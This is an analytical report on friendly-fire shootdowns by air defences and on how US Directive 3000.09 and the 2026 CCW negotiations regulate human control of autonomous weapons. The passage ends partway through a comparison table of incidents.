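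The pilots identified the helicopters as Hinds by sight, and no computer had classified them that way. If anything, the brief but correct Mode 4 reply was a reason to doubt the identification. The pilots gave more weight to what they saw, which was reasonable in principle but a poor choice after a single fast pass.

### The 2026 shootdowns over Kuwait and near Hormuz

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, list all three as lost to friendly fire.

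It is less clear who fired. The first accounts attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and later press reports attributed them to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. In December, the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed them to Kuwaiti air defences. The accounts may be compatible, since air defences can include fighters as well as missile batteries.

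The lesson for automation depends on whether an F/A-18 or one of Kuwait's Patriot batteries shot down the jets. An F/A-18 pilot has to choose a target and fire, whereas a Patriot battery's software might have misclassified the jets or even fired on them in automatic mode. The public accounts do not establish what the shooter saw, what the orders allowed or who gave permission. The press reports about the F/A-18 make human error more likely, but they are not an official finding.

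On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, US Central Command gave the first public American explanation, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", which followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces in the area. A full investigation is under way.

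An anonymous American official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the F-16. Iranian officials had already said that another American aircraft had hit it. But Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. Central Command did not name the type of aircraft that fired, so its statement does not establish that the aircraft had a pilot aboard.

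The Pentagon's official term for "friendly fire" is now "incorrect targeting". The term leaves open whether the pilot misidentified the target, which matters most here. It could mean that a pilot mistook the F-16 for an Iranian drone, an identification error much like those of 1994 and 2020. It could also mean that a pilot fired at a real drone and the missile followed the F-16 instead, which could happen even if the pilot had identified everything correctly.

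### Why these cases cannot show which is safer

The shootdowns of Flight 752 and the Black Hawks show that people can make the same identification errors without automatic fire. The Iranian operator misidentified an aircraft as a missile, as Patriot's computers did in 2003. The F-15 pilots misidentified friendly helicopters as hostile and treated a missing IFF reply as supporting evidence. Wrongful shootdowns can therefore happen without automation, though automation may make them more frequent.

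To compare the two, researchers would need to know how many chances each had to make a mistake. Suppose pilots wrongly fired twice in 100,000 encounters with friendly aircraft, and automatic batteries wrongly fired once in 10,000. The pilots would have caused more shootdowns, but the batteries would have an error rate five times as high.

No comparable figures exist for real operations. Armed forces investigate shootdowns, but they do not publish consistent counts of how often crews correctly held fire on a doubtful track. People and automatic systems also face different mixes of targets. Commanders tend to use automatic modes against fast missiles, when there is little time to check, while the F-15 pilots had minutes to examine two slow helicopters. Even with a full count, analysts would have to allow for that difference to determine whether a person or a machine was more likely to mistakenly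 fire.

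## US policy on autonomous weapons: Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. It governs how American forces develop, test and use weapons that can select their own targets, as well as weapons whose targets a person selects. The directive permits autonomous weapons, subject to conditions, and has never required a "human in the loop". That phrase does not appear in Pentagon policy, as the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

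### Which version is in force

The current text of Directive 3000.09 is probably the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that this version turned a vague review process into a clear procedure without adding any major new limits on autonomous weapons.

The directive is due for another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. (According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Department of Defense now uses "Department of War" as a second name under an executive order of September 2025.) In mid-August the department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version, and no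 replacement appears to have been made public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have a revision it has not released.

The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. It calls for faster adoption of military AI and for systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. This is close to supervisory control. A Patriot battery in automatic mode with an attentive crew would arguably qualify, so an update could follow the memorandum without requiring a person to approve each shot.

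### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive's categories correspond roughly to the modes of an air defence system.

| Category | Who selects the target | Closest air defence equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Semi-automatic mode |
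| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system, but an operator can step in and stop the engagement | Automatic mode with a crew watching |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The system, and no operator can step in | Automatic mode with no crew able to intervene |

A semi-autonomous weapon can find, track, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, as long as an operator decides which target to attack. An operator who approves a track that the computer has mislabelled has still selected the target. Under this definition, the missiles that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 were at most semi-autonomous, because the Vincennes's crew chose the airliner themselves. A weapon's category therefore does not indicate whether the operator understood what the target was.

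Operators may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type of aircraft. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. A similar problem could arise in the air if an enemy formation split up among friendly fighters.

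A weapon's category also depends on how its owners set it up. Just Security gives the example of Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole attack by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve the strike. Changing a setting or procedure could make the drone autonomous. The directive partly deals with this by treating any weapon with both autonomous and operator-approved modes as autonomous when deciding whether it needs special approval.

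CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definitions should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the weapon that does the damage. The air defence cases support this, because the computers and networks that produced the tracks caused much of the trouble, while the missiles generally hit what their crews or computers had aimed them at.

### The senior review and who can skip it

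A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, the weapon's design, testing, operator training and legality.

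The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 directive omits that restriction from its waiver clause but still requires legal reviews elsewhere. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative provision reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary of defense to give notice of waivers.

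Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers.

Many defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that attack "materiel targets" (equipment, not people) in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive too fast or with too many weapons at once for normal deliberation. The system must be protecting an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

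The exemption names no weapons, but it clearly describes systems like Patriot and Aegis. Both have an automatic mode for attacks that leave a crew too little time to approve each shot, and both let an operator intervene. But the wording doesn't fit all their uses. The Patriot battalion that shot down Nathan White's F/A-18 was protecting an advance on Baghdad, and troops on the move are not obviously an "installation". For crewed platforms, the 2012 exemption covered only "onboard defense", which poorly described a cruiser protecting an aircraft carrier. The 2023 version added networked defence, which describes that role much better.

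Both weapons entered service long before 2012, so the exemption matters mainly for upgrades. The Army could add an automatic function to Patriot without a senior review if it intended to use it only for this kind of defence. The Army would still have to follow the directive's general rules on design, testing and training.

There are good reasons for the exemption, since ships need a working defence while officials in Washington review the system. But it applies where supervision is hardest, because an operator facing a sudden or mass attack has the least time to notice a mistake. The limit to materiel targets would not have protected the Tornado's crew, because an aircraft is materiel on any ordinary reading, even with people inside.

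Exempt systems also miss a useful check before development, in which the senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". For an air defence system, non-targets would include friendly aircraft and airliners. The general rules require designers to minimise unintended engagements, but contain nothing as specific.

### Limits on time and area

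The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing, so the default without that input is to stop. For example, a commander might send an armed drone to search a ten-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If the drone has found nothing when the time is up and no operator answers, it may not keep searching and attack a target it finds later.

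This rule would have done little to prevent the air defence shootdowns, which took place within the times and areas commanders intended. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, misidentified its target but was right about where and when it could fire.

The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could be more useful. Commanders could have treated the approach to Ali Al Salem air base as such a constraint, and required a second source of identification before anyone fired at a track descending towards the runway. But the directive leaves commanders to identify such constraints themselves.

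### When communications fail

If communications with a drone or other uncrewed platform degraded or failed, the 2012 directive explicitly barred its semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone could finish attacking a tank its operator had picked, but it could not choose another.

The 2023 version leaves this rule out and mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", as one of many possible causes. The omission has a limited effect. In 2012 the rule was a condition for avoiding the senior review, and the Pentagon could still have approved a drone that broke it. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link drops has such a mode, so it needs the review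 unless one of the defensive exemptions applies. Designers no longer have a plain statement of what the weapon must do when it loses communications.

Other clauses partly fill this gap. A weapon that has run out of time and cannot reach its operator has to stop, because it cannot get further input. An operator-supervised system must also be designed so that its operator can intervene if something fails. If a remotely controlled gun defending a base loses its link, nobody can intervene, and the gun arguably no longer counts as supervised. This suggests that it should stop firing, although the directive does not explicitly require this. The drawback, as with an electronic lock on Iran's Tor, is that an enemy could stop the gun by jamming the link.

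The 2012 rule would not have prevented the shootdowns of the Tornado or Ukraine International Flight 752, even if it had been in force and had applied to Iran, because it covered uncrewed platforms and both launchers had crews. In the case of Flight 752, the operator also chose the target after failing to reach a coordination centre, so a rule about what machines may select would not have stopped the launch.

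### Showing what the system will do, and switching it off

Under the 2023 directive, an operator's display should make clear "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. The 2012 version also called for feedback on status but did not mention this division of work between operator and machine.

The shootdown of White's F/A-18 is the best argument for this clause. A display that met the 2023 standard would have warned the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" that the system would then fire automatically. That warning could well have saved White if someone had had time to read it.

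The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand. This requirement might also have helped aboard Vincennes, whose large screens did not show altitude.

The USS Gettysburg incident is a harder test of the requirement for status feedback, because the 2023 directive had been in effect for almost two years when the cruiser fired at two Super Hornets. Its crew wrongly believed that their IFF equipment was working. The requirement achieves little if the equipment cannot detect its own failure. The incident does not prove the requirement useless, however, because the fault was intermittent and Aegis is much older than the directive.

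The directive also requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions. Patriot's Weapon Safe feature, which lets a crew block automatic fire, is a good example of how this should work.

A clear procedure would probably not have saved the sailors aboard USS Stark. Nothing suggests the crew did not know how to switch on the Phalanx gun. They did not expect an attack, and their captain thought the gun was in a different mode. INS Hanit's captain did not know that an officer had turned off the ship's interceptor missiles. A rule that anyone who changes a weapon's default must tell the commander would have helped more in both cases, but the directive has no such rule.

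### Training and testing

Military departments must certify that operators have received training in a system's capabilities, and must review that training periodically. The aim is for operators and commanders to understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. Patriot crews in 2003 needed this training, because nobody had taught them that the computer could misclassify an aircraft as a missile.

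But the 2012 version already contained almost the same training requirement. Five years later, according to Hawley, Patriot operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. A training requirement is easy to meet on paper if nobody defines how proficient operators must become.

The directive sensibly requires tests to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. But enemy tactics had little to do with the loss of the Tornado, so tests should also include friendly aircraft that send no identification signal and communication links that fail. Somebody must then act on the results. Patriot's tests had exposed the misclassification problem before the war, and the Army had not fixed it.

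After a weapon enters service, changes must go through appropriate testing to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. Retired captain Kevin Eyer says that the Gettysburg received its Aegis software in a hurry and with serious faults, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. If Eyer is right, the Navy either tested the software poorly or accepted known faults.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog report published in October. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI capabilities did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's AI principles.

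### What is an "appropriate" level of human judgement?

The directive's central standard requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that the standard has no formal or agreed definition, and that rival terms, such as "meaningful human control", are just as ambiguous.

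The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations argued that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. It may also depend on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon could fail.

This reply is correct but incomplete. A rule that a person must approve every shot could overwhelm a battery under mass attack, and it would not have saved Flight 655, because a person did approve that shot. It would also have required too little of the F-15 pilots who destroyed two Black Hawks in 1994, since they had time to look again.

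Although one rule cannot suit every weapon, the Pentagon could define the standard for each weapon and type of target. For Patriot, the standard might allow automatic fire at a track on a steep ballistic path, but require a second source of evidence before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile near a friendly air base. An investigator could then establish whether a crew had met the standard. The current wording is too vague for that, and it would have been little help in deciding whether Gettysburg's captain used enough judgement.

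The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a partial definition in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to allow human supervision, provide ways to intervene or end an engagement, and have fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

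The draft's proposals on records may be its most valuable part. Weapons would have to record which targets they selected and why. Such data would have helped after White's death, when none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders was reported to be working. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Researchers could use it to start estimating how often these systems go wrong, which they cannot do from shootdowns alone. However, the draft gives the Pentagon's operational test office more work in a year when the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

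### Who may fire at a drone?

In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the US military's counter-drone work. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of further guidance, which is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

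Faster approvals might have helped Tower 22, where a request for a weapon that could shoot down drones went unfilled. But permission to buy or field a weapon is different from authority to fire it. Joint doctrine already allows short-range units to hold engagement authority against drones. A base commander could have that authority and still have a night crew that does not feel empowered to act, as happened at Tower 22.

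A crew can in turn delegate the decision to fire to the machine. A gun that automatically shoots at drones attacking a base would fit the directive's defensive exemption, as long as an operator supervised it. The Pentagon could therefore field the gun without a senior review, and a crew with engagement authority could set it to fire by default. Firing by default is easier to justify against small, slow drones than against fast tracks that might be aircraft, because a mistake would usually destroy a friendly drone. It would be much riskier near a runway or a helicopter pad.

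Congress may set some rules for these weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic" defences against small drones.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

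A one-page memo of 30 November sets the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach an initial ability to operate by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon will send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Officials also plan to consult Congress by the end of December about the command's acquisition powers and its "service-like authorities". According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

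In this memo, "authorities" means powers to run and equip an organisation. The organisation's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange", which means making fighting more expensive for the enemy than for the United States. Vincent's account of the memo mentions no change to engagement authority, so the existing rules presumably still apply. The Senate committee's draft would require a similar command whose duties expressly include doctrine and joint training, which bear much more directly on what a weapon should do when nobody acts.

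The new command could make a 2023 change to the directive more important. The change extended the defensive exemption to supervised systems that protect drones and uncrewed ships in the field. A drone boat could therefore fire automatically at an approaching aircraft with a weapon that had not gone through a senior review. The usual case for automatic fire rests on the people a missed missile would kill. It is much weaker for a drone boat, because waiting too long would lose the Navy a boat, while firing at the wrong aircraft could kill the aircraft's crew.

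## International negotiations on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces. Since 2014 governments have discussed wider rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to start developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They assigned a group of experts to write it in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding.

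The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. When the drafting ends, the experts are to recommend either a protocol, which would create legal duties for the states that joined it, or a non-binding framework, which would be closer to a public promise.

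### How governments arrived at a draft

The talks began with informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) followed. In 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant drafting the parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

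Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a "rolling text" as delegations commented. The text's unsettled legal status made drafting harder. On 3 September 2026, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed a paragraph partly about the manufacture of these weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening session because many delegations saw them as a package.

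The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What the draft would limit

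The central requirement proposed in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025, version of 18 December) is "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), so that their use complies with international law, above all the laws of war. States "should ensure" this control by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake by itself, keeping it within "a defined perimeter" and using it only against "military objects". They should also ensure that it cannot change its mission significantly without human intervention, and that it "can be deactivated in a timely manner" or can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

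In den Bosch said in September that the adopted report still required human judgement and control and specified measures for exercising them. But delegations had changed the text considerably since December, so the December wording shows which limits governments were discussing but not exactly what they agreed.

The table applies those limits to a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The details in the middle column are illustrative.

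| Limit in the December draft | What it might mean for the battery | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types of targets | Automatic fire only at ballistic missiles | The computer labels a friendly jet a ballistic missile |
| Duration | Automatic mode ends after two hours unless someone renews it | A mistake within the two hours |
| Area | Automatic fire only at tracks heading for the defended site | A friendly aircraft flies towards the site to land |
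| Number of engagements | A person must renew permission after every four | A mistake in the first four |
| Deactivation | The crew can switch off automatic fire | Nobody recognises the mistake in time |

A limit on target types is only as reliable as the system that identifies the targets. Patriot had classified Nathan White's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the aircraft would have qualified as a permitted target under the test in the first row.

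The cap on engagements is more promising. If 20 missiles arrived at once, a crew with a cap of four would have to renew permission four times. At five seconds each, that would delay the last shot by 20 seconds, compared with 100 seconds if the crew approved every engagement separately. A cap could save a second friendly aircraft, though not the first, if somebody noticed the mistake before the crew renewed permission.

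The draft does not specify what a weapon should do if nobody acts. A system that waits for approval and one that fires unless an operator stops it could both meet the requirement for timely deactivation. The draft also does not address what should happen when a crew loses contact with its headquarters, as the crew in Iran did before shooting down Flight 752.

The draft also has a narrower purpose than preventing every wrongful shootdown. It would require states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. Shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake is not normally such a violation, so this duty would probably not cover the Patriot or Gettysburg shootdowns. The draft's clauses on reducing "unintended engagements" would help more. They say states should provide understandable interfaces, train people in what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do, and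 take measures against automation bias.

### Does the text cover existing air defences?

The December draft does not mention air defence. It allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but names none. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament reported that In den Bosch acknowledged controversy over whether the definition should include existing systems, including defensive ones. Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that in September 2025 delegations were still arguing about both the definition and the meaning of human control.

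The definition adopted a year later probably covers Patriot and Aegis. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as a result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Both systems can do this in automatic mode. An operator who watches but does nothing has not intervened, so supervision alone would not exclude a system. Because the definition depends on a system's capabilities, a Patriot battery might count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew kept it in semi-automatic mode.

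Under the December draft, a system could be an autonomous weapon even if a person had set its target parameters, as Aegis crews do when they enter doctrine statements. It could also count even if its owners used it only to destroy objects, which is how they would describe shooting down missiles.

The definition may reach well beyond the launcher. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares it with earlier drafts, which covered only "functionally integrated" components. Those drafts would have excluded a weather station that sent data to a missile battery, since the battery could fire without it. The adopted wording covers components merely "operating together". Sari doubts in den Bosch's statement that the meaning was the same. In a network, different sensors may supply the data for each shot, so it may be impossible to say in advance which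 equipment belongs to the autonomous weapon. States might then have to carry out legal reviews of sensors and software that are not weapons themselves.

A broad definition would help catch faults like those in Gettysburg's IFF equipment, which a review of the launcher alone would miss. But if the definition could cover almost every radar and data link, it would be hard to apply, and governments might respond by excluding air defence altogether.

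Switzerland's delegate described a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, so a system could be covered without being banned. The December draft would prohibit using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. A well-tested system defending a ship at sea would probably pass this test. A battery beside a busy airport would be harder to justify if its software was known to mistake aircraft for missiles.

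### Bode and Watts on "meaningless" control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. It has been central to the debate since, but governments have not agreed on a definition. Researchers commonly divide it into three parts: technological limits on the weapon, limits on the conditions of its use, and the interaction between operator and machine when the machine selects a target.

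Air defence systems do fairly well on the first two, because crews use them within set parameters and in controlled environments. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that they do badly on the third, and that this has consequences for any treaty. Their argument has four steps:

1. Militaries have handed more and more air defence tasks to machines, so operators have moved from active control to passive supervision.
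2. In some engagements this supervision is meaningless, because the system works too fast, the tasks are too complex and the demands on the operator are too great.
3. Militaries have carried on adding automation anyway. Their practice has become an unstated norm, a shared understanding that a reduced human role is appropriate.
4. This norm undercuts attempts to write meaningful human control into law, particularly if governments do not openly examine what they already do.

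Bode and Watts base this on a catalogue of automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems from around the world, and on case studies of four systems involved in shootdowns. The case studies cover Iran Air Flight 655, Ukraine International Flight 752, the Patriot friendly-fire incidents, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. They published the study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, and openly support a new treaty.

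The history of Patriot is strong evidence for the move from control to supervision. The shootdowns of Flights 655 and 752 fit less well, because in both cases a person chose to fire. Those people were badly mistaken about the target, which is a different problem from having too small a role.

The claim about a norm is the hardest to test. Militaries might use automatic modes because missiles leave them no time, without holding any wider belief about how much control people should have. Researchers could also find an unstated norm in almost any practice that nobody has objected to. Militaries have sometimes increased human control, as the United States did when it restricted Patriot after 2003. Bode and Watts acknowledge some tactical changes but see no fundamental reassessment.

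American policy is better evidence for a norm. It exempts many supervised defensive systems from its senior review of autonomous weapons, a written judgement that supervision is normally enough for this kind of weapon. The norm is therefore more explicit than Bode and Watts suggest.

The prediction about a treaty is also plausible, because a government could read "context-appropriate" control to mean whatever its air defence crews already do. The December draft makes this easy, since a battery in automatic mode could comply with most of it. But a treaty could also improve existing practice if its clauses on training and automation bias were specific enough for outsiders to check compliance.

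### What a sample of failures can show

Bode and Watts chose their case studies because something had gone wrong. This is a sensible way to find out how control fails, and the cases support their claim that it has been meaningless "in some situations". The cases cannot establish how common those situations are, because the sample omits successful interceptions, such as those of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot crews engaged in 2003. It also omits occasions when operators rightly doubted a machine, as those at two other Patriot batteries apparently did that April. The catalogue does not show how common such failures are either, because it records what systems can do and not how often their crews caught mistakes.

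The selection also leaves out air defences that failed to fire, such as those of USS Stark and INS Hanit. All four case studies concern people killed by defences that did fire. If Bode and Watts had included the two ships, they would have had to weigh the danger of automation against the danger of leaving it off.

They also claim that control has become "increasingly meaningless". To test for this change, researchers would need comparable engagements from different decades, including uneventful ones, and a consistent way to measure what the operators understood.

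A large number of successful interceptions would not refute Bode and Watts, because an operator who approves every recommendation without understanding any of them will have a perfect record as long as the computer is right. It would be more revealing to know how often operators reject wrong labels, which armed forces could measure in exercises by feeding crews false tracks. Bode and Watts's first recommendation is that states disclose their current practices, which would make such evidence much easier to obtain.

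### Three conditions for control

Bode and Watts want international law to require three things of anyone who controls a weapon's targeting:

- a working understanding of how the system makes targeting decisions, including known weaknesses such as misclassified tracks
- enough understanding of the situation
- the capacity to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting them.

Operators should also be able to abort an attack.

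The crew that shot down the RAF Tornado arguably met none of the three conditions, because they lacked the training, the data link and the time. Gettysburg's crew also fell short, because they did not know their IFF equipment had failed. Investigators of a shootdown should therefore ask whether the crew met these conditions, not only whether a person pressed the button.

These conditions would be much more demanding as law. Bode and Watts call them "hard boundaries" and apply them to specific targeting decisions. Taken literally, the conditions would outlaw automatic fire against a mass ballistic missile attack, the situation in which it is easiest to justify. A more workable rule would let commanders do most of the scrutiny beforehand, when they decide which targets the system may engage automatically. Bode and Watts would probably object, because they put most weight on control at the moment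 of use, and the Army's poor advance decisions about Patriot give them some reason to object.

They call strict training necessary but "not a panacea", and say that human control over specific targeting decisions will always have limits.

### What governments and the Red Cross want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants a binding treaty, but its proposals would still allow automatic missile defence. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Tanks and warships have crews, so the ban evidently does not cover every target with people inside. Fighter aircraft would presumably be permitted targets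 too.

The ICRC's reason for this limit is that some objects are military only for a time. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon, and a machine might still attack it, whereas a missile never becomes a civilian object. The argument is good, but it does not address the main danger in air defence, which is that the supposed missile may be an airliner or a friendly jet. The ICRC's demand that identification be "adequately predictable and reliable", with tests in realistic and varied conditions, addresses that danger more directly.

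According to the ICRC, the draft circulated in July 2026 had dropped the earlier versions' restriction on targets. In den Bosch did not mention restoring it when he summarised his changes on 3 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) concentrated on keeping the paragraph about the human role.

Support for a treaty is broad. During the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), although JURIST describes the 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria's delegate said that "humans must always remain in control" and warned against "a myriad of national approaches" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High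 Contracting Parties*). The delegate did not say whether a crew watching a battery in automatic mode is in control.

Russia's delegate replied at the same meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its "specific forms and methods". The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Under Russia's approach, one country could require human approval for every shot while another let a battery fire by default, and both could say that they had kept human control. This is very close to the outcome that Bode and Watts fear.

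The United States also opposes new binding rules and says existing law is sufficient, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). In November it favoured voluntary norms, which would let the country keep its exemption for supervised defensive systems. Britain and China welcomed the experts' report in September and wanted further work by consensus. Neither delegation addressed defensive systems or called for a treaty in its statement.

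The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the November conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately. Thöni's view is reasonable for a body that decides by consensus, because the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument and not just its elements. But the finished text will also need consensus, so the United States or Russia could block any clause that required defensive systems to wait for a person's approval by default.

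Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations elsewhere, such as to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote and has already passed resolutions on the subject. The latest, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that both the laws of war and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. Other countries could agree a treaty without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind the countries that build the Tor, Patriot and Aegis.

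## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to choose a default

The table compares six incidents in which people or machines attacked the wrong aircraft and two in which a ship failed to defend itself. The times are roughly how long somebody had to recognise the target or the threat.

| Incident | Standing orders | Machine mode | Who or what decided to fire | Identification failure | Communications | Time | Outcome |
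|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Self-defence permitted | Gun on standby | Nobody | Crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi but thought it harmless | Lookout's warning did not reach the officer in charge | 9 minutes before the first launch | 37 sailors killed |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Positive identification, unless the target showed hostile intent | Manual or semi-automatic | Captain | Military IFF reply tied to the wrong aircraft; climb reported as a descent | Pilot probably did not hear or recognise the warnings | 7 minutes | 290 killed |
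| Black Hawks, 1994 | Enforce a no-fly zone | Manual | Two pilots | Helicopters mistaken for Iraqi Hinds | Fighters and helicopters on different frequencies | 8 minutes | 26 killed |
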